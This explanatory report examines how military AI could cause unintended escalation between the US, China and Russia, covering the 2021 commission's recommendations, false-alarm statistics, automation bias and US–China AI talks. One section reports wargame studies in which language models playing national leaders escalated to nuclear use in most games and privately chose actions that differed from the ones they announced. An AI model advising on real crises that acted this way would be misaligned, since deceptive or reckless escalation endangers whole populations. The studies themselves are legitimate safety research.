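# Military AI and the risk of unintended escalation between the United States, China and Russia

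## What did the commission warn of in 2021, and what did it recommend?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, sort surveillance data, steer drones and advise commanders. The United States, China and Russia all pursue such systems, and all have nuclear weapons. One worry is that military AI could start or widen a fight between them when no leader wanted it.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) officially raised that worry in the United States. Congress created the commission through the defence authorisation act for 2019. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Its charter was to find ways for the country to keep a technological advantage in AI (Klare, 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*), so preventing escalation was never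 its main task. The commission released its Final Report on 1 March 2021. The warning is in Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*.

### The terms

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or enter an arms race. Crisis stability, one part of it, means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The idea goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that the fear of being struck first can itself push a state to strike first. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, added that a frightened state is more likely to fire a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent than to attempt a disarming strike. He also complained that Cold War modellers included silo numbers and missile accuracy but left out panic, bad advice and misperception because they could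 not quantify them.

The three governments use the phrase "strategic stability" differently. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed on a narrow meaning, the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike (Trenin, *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, 2019). In Acton's reading, by 2013 US officials mostly kept to that meaning, Russian officials extended it to include the balance of conventional forces, and many Chinese writers doubted that the concept fitted a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States. Diplomats who agree to discuss "AI and strategic stability" may therefore have different subjects in mind.

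Unintended escalation occurs when a conflict grows wider or more violent than its leaders intended, through accident, misreading or an act whose effect they did not foresee. It can begin without a shot being fired. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a machine that crosses into another state's territory. The paper, one of the commission's sources, also describes confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. These include sharing information, admitting observers, agreeing rules for military operations and limiting the readiness of forces. Past examples are the US–Soviet hotline of 1963 and the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between the two countries'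 navies.

An AI-enabled weapon system uses AI for some function, such as recognising targets, whether or not a human makes each decision. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Software that picks out possible targets in drone footage for a human analyst is AI-enabled but not autonomous, while a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by fixed rules can be autonomous without using AI.

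### The warning and the four judgments

The commission expected military and even humanitarian benefits from well-tested systems, but warned that their unchecked use around the world could lead to unintended escalation. Systems might fail to perform as intended, rival systems might interact on the battlefield in untested ways, and humans or machines might misread a signal or a move. A faster, more automated war would also leave less time to calm things down. The commission covered these causes in a single paragraph and cited no incident or experiment to support them.

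The commission spent many more pages on law and trust, where it made four judgments. The first was that armed forces can use AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems lawfully if a human commander or operator authorises the use and engineers have designed and tested the system properly. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. AI might help attackers make that distinction. The commission cited a study in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents where US forces caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan. In the commission's view, once a human has approved an attack on a target or group of targets, the machine may complete the remaining steps alone. How often it should stop for fresh approval depends on the setting, with more stops in a city than on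 the open sea floor. The commission rejected a rule that a human must approve every step, because commanders might then fall back on unguided weapons that do more damage.

Second, the commission judged that the Department of Defense's existing procedures are good enough. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, and a system must be tested again if it is changed.

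Third, the commission found little evidence that US competitors had comparable procedures. Russia and China had published no equivalent of the directive. Russia had sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria, and the Chinese manufacturer Ziyan was advertising its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. These examples suggest that such procedures were missing, but they may exist in secret. The commission itself wrote that the Russian and Chinese processes "are secret, if they exist at all".

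Last, the commission refused to support a global ban on autonomous weapons. States had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and still hadn't agreed on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need short-notice access to the code inside weapons, which states would be unlikely to grant. Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that keep their word. A treaty could also make it harder for US forces to fight alongside any ally that joined. The commission was open to rules on particular technologies once someone could verify compliance.

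### The five recommendations

1. The United States should state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. The commission wanted the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic account of nuclear policy. It hoped to reduce rivals' fear of a surprise attack launched by AI.
2. US officials should discuss AI and crisis stability in the existing Strategic Security Dialogue with Russia and create an equivalent with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade. Each side would learn the other's doctrine and where it feared rapid escalation. The talks might later yield an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the 1972 naval model. They might also yield "automated escalation tripwires", built-in stops that prevent a system from escalating in specified situations unless a human intervenes.
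3. The United States and its allies should develop standards for building, testing and using these weapons, because badly designed ones could behave unpredictably. The commission also saw these consultations as a chance to warn allies against joining a ban.
4. The Departments of Defense and Energy should look for ways to verify future agreements without exposing military secrets. One idea was for weapons to keep records of their operation that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check.
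5. The government should fund research on stopping the spread of such weapons, for instance features that lock out unauthorised users. The precedent was the permissive action link, a lock against unauthorised arming of a nuclear weapon, which the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The commission admitted that an AI equivalent might not exist.

The commission's nuclear rule reserves only the launch decision for humans. In an endnote, the commission accepted that AI should help with early warning, detecting launches and combining data from several sensors to weed out false alarms. A president could therefore follow the rule while acting on a warning that software had put together. In the CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre were more cautious about early warning because nuclear attacks are too rare to supply much training data, older warning systems have a history of false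 alarms, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### Can a pledge that nobody can verify still stabilise?

The commission rejected a ban partly because it thought promises from Moscow and Beijing would be empty, yet its leading proposal was to seek a promise from them that it knew could not be verified. It argued that such pledges could still be stabilising as a response to "a classic prisoner's dilemma", because countries confident that others are not building risky launch systems would have less incentive to build their own.

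The commission was describing an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint in return. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so confidence in the other's restraint wouldn't change its choice. The following made-up payoffs for one state show the difference, with "automate" meaning to hand the launch decision to a machine.

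| The state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Automate (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |
| Automate (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |

Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival restrains. Restraint is worth 3*p* on average. In the assurance game, automating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above one half. A pledge that raises the estimate from 40% to 60% changes the best choice, even without inspections. If a state that automates alone gets 4 instead of 2, automating is worth 1 + 3*p*. That exceeds the value of restraint by 1 at every value of *p*, so the pledge doesn't change the best choice.

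The commission's argument can work, although the label attached to it would defeat it if it were accurate. But the commission still has to explain why anyone would believe the pledge. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in 1990, and it applies to the numbers above. Even a state that plans to automate gets 2 if its rival shows restraint and only 1 if it doesn't. The state will therefore promise restraint whatever it plans, to encourage its rival to show restraint, so on Aumann's logic the promise carries no information.

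In experiments, people are less strict than that. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play games with this structure for money, and one player in each pair sent a written, non-binding statement of intent. With the message, 86% of pairs reached the best joint outcome, compared with between 13% and 21% without it, depending on the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only 10% of all moves were cooperative. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found a weaker effect in an assurance game where both players sent messages. By Charness's account, talk raised cooperative moves there from 19% to 42%, but most pairs still missed the best outcome.

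One variation of the Barcelona experiment closely resembles the nuclear case, although its subjects were students playing for pesetas, not senior military officers. When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, behaviour came closer to Aumann's prediction and most of the benefit of talking disappeared. A state that signs a pledge after building an automatic launch system is in the same position as those senders. Russia may be such a state, because the Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter, a partly automated "dead hand" meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership.

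Much also depends on how many states would automate regardless of what others did. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modelled two players who each prefer mutual restraint but suspect that the other might always arm. Under some conditions, that suspicion alone makes an arms race certain. If players who always arm are rare enough, cheap talk (non-binding communication) can bring the chance of a race close to zero. The players may also disagree about the payoffs. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed US senators and stand-ins for the Soviet elite, and concluded that the superpowers saw the payoffs differently and that neither saw them correctly.

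A government's motive to automate nuclear launch may have little to do with whether its rival does the same. If it fears losing its leaders in a first strike, it wants assured retaliation whether a person or a machine gives the order on the other side. Horowitz and Scharre noted in the CNAS paper that a dead hand could even make such a government feel less need to launch on an ambiguous warning. A state confident that its surviving forces could retaliate has little reason to take the risk of automating. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes this point about AI in nuclear systems generally. The commission conceded part of this argument in another endnote, which says that leaders who trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order are unlikely to change their minds because of a political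 agreement.

The commission also wanted a strong international campaign to condemn Russia and China if they refused to sign. That pressure might get them to sign, but their signatures would be less informative, since even a state with a dead hand would have a reason to sign.

The case for the pledge rests more on how little signatories would give up than on its power to change a determined rival's behavior. The United States already reserved the launch decision for the president, so it would give up nothing. Horowitz and Scharre thought the other signatories would lose little if one cheated, since most would be promising only what they already did. A pledge can reassure an undecided government, but it probably will not move one that fears a decapitation strike.

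### Reactions in 2021

Arms control specialists had helped to shape the chapter, which left them less to object to. On 24 November 2020, a group of them met representatives of the commission through the Arms Control Association and argued for human control of nuclear decisions, tripwires, and talks with Russia and China. According to Klare, the final report included all three in some form.

Critics objected to the parts of the report surrounding these safeguards. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* was the harshest. It acknowledged the cautions about machines and lethal decisions but treated the report as, by and large, a call for a new Cold War. Work, one of the commission's leaders, told the press that this was no time for "incremental budgets", a remark that Brookings' *It Is Time to Negotiate Global Treaties on Artificial Intelligence*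 quoted before arguing for treaties instead. The commission's answer was that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and that a ban would not hold American rivals back. That answer supports competing but does not show that the safeguards were in proportion to the competition. The safeguards were modest. One recommendation restated existing policy, one proposed talks, one proposed standards and two would fund research, and none obliged the United States to give up a weapon it had or planned.

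CNAS held a panel on the report four days after its release (*Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021). Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the nuclear pledge and the talks. She had also heard the report described as strongly in favour of autonomous weapons by people who had read its chapter on making the Pentagon ready for AI as fast as possible. Horowitz called the recommendations "responsible and realistic" and thought they went further than US negotiating positions had. Scharre, who chaired the panel, disclosed that he and Horowitz had been consultants to the commission.

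Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks to Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2021) presented the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Almost everyone agrees on keeping autonomous weapons away from nuclear launch, so the hard part is deciding what other limits to set. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, and a system that learns its targets adds to this uncertainty. The Red Cross wanted strict limits on which types of weapon could be used and in what situations, with humans able to intervene and switch the weapon off. The commission had accepted part of this when it called for more frequent human approval in cities, but it let each military decide how much approval to require.

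The commission's position therefore depends heavily on its second judgment, about US procedures. At the CNAS panel, Toner interpreted that judgment as a claim that existing checks would stop an unfit weapon, not that such weapons were coming. Horowitz replied that the question was whether one trusts the Pentagon to hold back a weapon it could not test. Scharre's impression was that the message from senior leaders was mostly to go faster and sort out testing later. The commission pointed to the department's record and its directive, but a later administration can set different priorities. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a US memo prioritizing faster adoption of AI would contravene the human-judgment standard the commission had relied on.

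## How could military AI start or widen a war that nobody intended?

Suppose a Chinese and an American uncrewed patrol boat meet near a disputed reef in the western Pacific. Each has sensors, a small weapon and software that can steer and defend the boat when its radio link drops. They collide, or one of them fires, and both governments have to decide how to respond. Both countries plan to rely on such craft. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, argued that they will need some autonomy because each side would try to cut the other's communications in a war.

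Losing a drone boat kills nobody, and several more things have to go wrong before the loss leads to a war. AI could contribute to each of them.

### The encounter at sea

Two boats can end up in a fight even if the software on both works as designed. Each navy tests its software against its own craft, and perhaps against a guess at the other side's, but nobody has tested the two together. Suppose one boat turns to keep its distance. The other boat's software classifies the turn as an attempt to block it and speeds up. The first boat's software then classifies the higher speed as an attack run and opens fire.

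Restraint might not prevent escalation if an autonomous weapon misinterprets it. A human captain who slows down may be offering a pause. Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, warned in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a weapon programmed to exploit every opening might treat the pause as a chance to attack. It could also classify a show of resolve as preparation for a strike.

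People also misread each other, so machines would add to the danger only if they did worse. In a 2014 simulation for the U.S. Department of Defense, which involved no AI, the Chinese side moved mobile missiles out of their garrison to keep them safe. The American side took this as a signal of resolve and sent ballistic missile submarines to sea. The Chinese side then deployed its own submarines as a deliberate signal, which the Americans never noticed.

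After the shooting, each government has to work out whether anyone ordered it. The boat may have followed its programmed rules, malfunctioned or been hacked, or a remote operator may have fired. Shugart writes that another state cannot readily check, among other things, whether software or a person is controlling an uncrewed craft, when its programming allows it to shoot, or which state operates it. Washington might truthfully report a software fault, and Beijing might dismiss the report because a government that had ordered the attack would give the same excuse. The location would make the dispute worse because, in Shugart's view, China would probably believe that the incident happened in its own waters, while the United States would see a challenge to freedom of navigation.

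Governments can accept some losses of this kind without escalating. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. The drone crashed, but no wider fight followed. CNAS (2024) pointed out that the Russian pilot's conduct would have violated the US–Russian Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The lack of a crew may have made the pilot bolder, but it also gave Washington less reason to retaliate. Shugart sees some value in this, since attacking drones could let states respond in a crisis without killing anyone. The collision does not show how a government would react to a machine that acted on its own, because a pilot was flying the Russian aircraft.

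Countries may also stop showing restraint once people are killed. In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study based on a wargame in which the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance a dominant China and all sides had autonomous systems. Players changed how much autonomy their machines had in order to signal resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. But people died in the game, and Yuna Wong, one of the researchers, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that "it was a different game after that." A single exploratory game can show one way escalation could happen, but not how often it would.

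### False data and false alarms

A government might also respond to an attack that never took place. If a sensor fails or an opponent feeds it false signals, software could combine the bad data with other reports and label the result a missile launch, leading a commander to fire back.

Something close to this happened without AI in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964. Bad weather and spurious radar returns helped persuade the Americans that North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked them. The attack appears never to have happened, but the United States escalated to direct war with North Vietnam. Shugart calls it perhaps the best example of a somewhat inadvertent escalation. He says "somewhat" because the US defence secretary appears to have lied to Congress to deepen American involvement.

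In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported the warning to his superiors as a malfunction rather than an attack.

An illustrative calculation shows why it can be statistically sound to doubt an alarm, as Petrov did. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would catch 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

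If a second sensor of equal quality were added, with errors independent of the first's, both sensors would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks, but they would give a false alarm together on only about one of the 100 million days. About 99% of double alarms would therefore be genuine.

If *p* is the chance of an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Small changes in the assumed values can change this share substantially.

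| Assumption | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 99% |
| Two sensors, with 1 in 100 false alarms common to both | 49% |
| Two sensors that share every false alarm | 1% |
| One sensor, when the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| One sensor that gives a false alarm on 1 day in a million | 50% |

Independence between AI systems is hard to achieve. Two systems could share errors if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks or if both took data from the same satellite, and an opponent who had learnt to fool one might fool both. A commander who has no time to wait for the second sensor also loses the benefit of an independent check, and is left with the 1% figure for a single sensor.

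Fear can also lead leaders to trust a false alarm. If the clash between the patrol boats convinces them that the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, they will think a single alarm is 91% likely to be real. They would be right if the danger had risen that far, but if it were still one in a million, the alarm would be 99% likely to be false.

### Advice that nobody checks

Having a person review the alarm helps only if that person is willing to doubt it. An officer with only a few minutes to decide might pass on a high-confidence warning because the system has been reliable in exercises. Superiors would then treat the warning as a human judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too readily, could therefore undo human control even when everyone follows the formal procedure.

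Automation bias seems to depend on how much people know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with help from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were civilians with no lives at stake, so the results may not apply to soldiers. If they do, a force that has just adopted a system and given its officers a short course on it could be the most likely to over-rely on it.

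Commenting in Defense One (2026) on a study of cadets, Horowitz thought that training could reduce automation bias but added that the cadets' preparation was probably not typical of the military. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examined US Army and Navy air defence incidents alongside cases from aviation and Tesla's Autopilot, and warned that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. An undergraduate thesis summarised in *AI-nuclear integration* came closer to the nuclear case by putting participants in Petrov's position with an AI adviser, and it also reported automation bias in both humans and language models.

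People can also err in the other direction when deciding how much to trust a system. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes a cycle in which people overrate a new system at first and may underrate it after it has improved. By this account, the early years, which armed forces are in now, are the most dangerous.

### The pressure to strike first

A false alarm or an unclear incident does less harm if leaders can safely wait before responding, but at sea they may feel that they can't. Shugart argues that in the missile age, the side that attacks effectively first usually wins a naval battle, and that a surprise salvo can turn the smaller fleet into the larger one within minutes. China's missiles would do much more damage to aircraft on the ground and ships in port than to those already in the air or at sea. After the clash at the reef, each commander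 would know that the other was thinking about the advantage of striking first.

AI would worsen the problem by shortening the time available. Laird writes that a state that expects to lose at machine speed might attack first, and that once fighting starts, it might move faster than leaders can exchange messages or consider a way out. Horowitz adds that fear of a sudden defeat could push states towards launch on warning (firing nuclear weapons before incoming missiles land) or towards giving lower-ranking commanders advance authority to fire. However, most of the incentive to shoot first comes from missiles and would exist without AI.

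The nuclear version of this fear concerns submarines and mobile missile launchers. States rely on them for a second strike, meaning retaliation after a nuclear attack, because they are hard to find. AI could make them easier to find by combining data from drones, satellites and seabed sensors. If leaders believe an opponent can track these forces, they may want to use them in a crisis before they lose them. Beijing might therefore wonder whether the American boat at the reef had been looking for Chinese submarines. That suspicion would be enough to create this pressure, even if Washington had no such plan.

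Horowitz doubts that AI will make such a strike practical soon. An attacker would have to track every mobile launcher across a large country at once, pass on the positions and hit the launchers before they moved again. Finding submarines would also be hard, because underwater drones have small batteries and struggle to communicate through seawater, and monitoring even a chokepoint would take a very large number of sensors. These are strong objections to the claim that AI will expose nuclear forces, but weaker objections to the claim that leaders will fear it, since a government cannot be sure what its rival has built.

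Conventional strikes could also make a country fear for its nuclear forces. Laird imagines a war in the Baltic around 2030, in which NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to drive back an invasion. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same kinds of networks, so Moscow might conclude that NATO was preparing to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could.

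### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are also interested in using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as advisers. Researchers have tested how these models behave by having them play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers, facing one another and copies of themselves. Each turn, both models announced an intended action and privately chose their actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

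In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario, because they came as part of particular crises, but the result is consistent with the concern about shortened decision time.

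Payne also built the uncertainty that the patrol boats would create into the simulation. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of being accidentally replaced by a more violent one, and only the side that had made the move learned that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through such accidents, while Gemini chose it deliberately once.

The rules of the game help explain the 95%. The side that took the more violent action gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so escalating was often a good strategy. Payne also acknowledged that 21 games were too few for firm statistics and that newer models might behave differently.

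Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an earlier experiment in 2024, using five models of that time. Eight AI-run countries responded to one another over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions, and each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Yet *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. Nuclear use was nearly universal in Payne's experiment, and the contrast suggests that the rate depends heavily on the models and the game.

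A model's advice may also depend on the language of the prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) gave nine models the same history of nine escalating rounds and asked for a decision in the tenth, varying only the language.

Comparing models with people is more useful for judging what a model would add to a government. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts through a fictional US–China crisis and had language models simulate the same teams. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in individual actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the simulated decisions. A model that cannot represent such differences would be poor at predicting what a particular foreign leader will do.

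A simulation can show that a given model, with a given prompt, will recommend a nuclear strike, and a defence ministry ought to know that before it takes the model's advice. But the frequency of strikes in a game does not measure how likely a government is to launch one, because real leaders have colleagues who object and could lose cities in a war. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, likewise argues that abstract contests between models offer limited insight into real escalation.

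### The case that AI could make crises safer

One experiment with human players found no sign that a rival's AI made them more aggressive. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recruited 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience for *Algorithmic Stability*. They faced a nuclear-armed rival with scripted moves. Some players received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and others did not know them. The two groups' initial crisis strategies did not differ significantly, and most players in both groups combined diplomacy or economic pressure with other measures.

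With only 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested how people act when they know or don't know about a rival's AI, and no autonomous weapon in it did anything unexpected. CSIS argues more broadly that better information reduces uncertainty and so supports deterrence. The players wanted each side to understand the other's AI, and some feared that an automated warning system might misread their extra surveillance flights.

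A better argument for optimism is that AI could reduce false alarms. If it cut a sensor's false alarms from one day in 10,000 to one in a million, the share of alarms that were genuine would rise from 1% to 50%. Horowitz argues that recognizing a launch faster could also give leaders more time to think, and that machines could prevent mistakes by tired or poorly trained people. These benefits depend on leaders using the extra minutes to check the warning and on the system working in a real attack, for which developers have almost no real data.

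Armed forces have their own reasons for caution. Horowitz points out that they want weapons that work and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that elected leaders who proposed handing nuclear decisions to AI would lose their jobs, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share such power. This is persuasive about the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but less so about warning systems and patrol boats, where armed forces can delegate decisions to AI without a leader announcing it.

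Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in a 2026 paper that the risk lies in how organisations fit AI into their training, doctrine and routines. Public debate tends to start instead with an algorithm that launches a nuclear weapon by itself, which governments find fairly easy to disavow. The paper also argued that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so how fast AI improves matters less than people assume. Slow adoption would leave time to find faults, though a force under pressure in a war might not use that time.

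There is no publicly documented case of military AI causing an escalation between major powers. Horowitz wrote in spring 2026 that the use of AI in nuclear systems was at too early a stage for an empirical test. The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 escalated quickly to Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan, but Perry World House lists it among general nuclear dangers, separately from its discussion of AI. American, Chinese and Russian forces have not fought one another with military AI, so there have been very few opportunities for it to cause such an escalation.

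## What have US talks with China and Russia produced?

The commission wanted the US, Chinese and Russian governments to discuss military AI before an incident forced them to. American and Chinese experts had already started in October 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing opened a dialogue on AI and national security. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds up to June 2026. Diplomats call such talks track 2 because the scholars and former officials who take part cannot commit a government. Talks between serving officials are track 1.

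### The unofficial talks

Much of the early work was on vocabulary. Each team wrote its own glossary of AI terms to show the other exactly what it meant by them, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. This matters because both governments now say they favour "human control", which can mean anything from approving each shot to switching a system on.

The dialogue has continued through bad periods in the relationship. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, one of the American participants, said mutual interest had sustained it even though the two governments do not trust each other. He argued that unofficial "track 2" talks let experts try out ideas that busy officials have no time to develop and that governments can deny. His colleague Ryan Hass admitted that some rounds feel as if they achieve nothing.

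In September 2026 two participants published proposals that went well beyond what the governments had agreed, as Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and control or strategically important infrastructure. A faulty or hijacked system could launch such an attack, and the victim might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered it. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could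 not use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas, and some Chinese experts would go more slowly. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the June collection, advised building on principles the two countries already share instead of rushing into substantive military talks. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control was unrealistic, and suggested examining each step in deploying and using nuclear weapons to find where both sides could accept a red line.

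### Official talks with China, 2024 to September 2026

The first official dialogue on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Hass called them "shambolic" because the two sides had not prepared properly and arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

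The Geneva talks produced little beyond a willingness to meet again. In August 2024 a Chinese press release indicated that there would be a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, 2024), but it did not happen, and the channel lapsed when the US administration changed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

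China ended talks with the United States on nuclear risk in July 2024, citing US arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping achieved more than their officials had. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was close to the rule the commission had asked for and, like that rule, doesn't cover early-warning software. Before the talks of September 2026, Asia Society called the statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whom Baptista and Chen cite, called it an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

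Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). They also announced "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Davenport reads the phrase as a Chinese attempt to frame the whole relationship, with politics and economics mattering as much as the military balance. Trump said that he had raised "denuclearization" and received a very positive response, but the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

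The new dialogue began in September as part of the trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where US officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi then visited Washington, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

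The American account of the Washington summit was more specific than the Chinese one. In the passages that Lonergan quotes, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November 2026, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". According to the Chinese readout, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and AI must stay under human control.

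The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese readout still called it AI. The difference is probably only in the label, but "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, which the software on a patrol boat is not. Officials will need a definition to decide whether a collision at sea is an "SI incident".

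### A dialogue run by the Treasury

The commission had wanted AI to be one item in a strategic security dialogue between people who deal with nuclear forces and military crises. The officials who set up the 2026 talks deal mainly with tariffs. A treasury secretary can secure agreement on a channel, but he is poorly placed to explain why a navy's drone opened fire. In China, AI is formally part of the foreign ministry's arms control work, handled by a dedicated department, while in Washington, Baptista and Chen point out, responsibility is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

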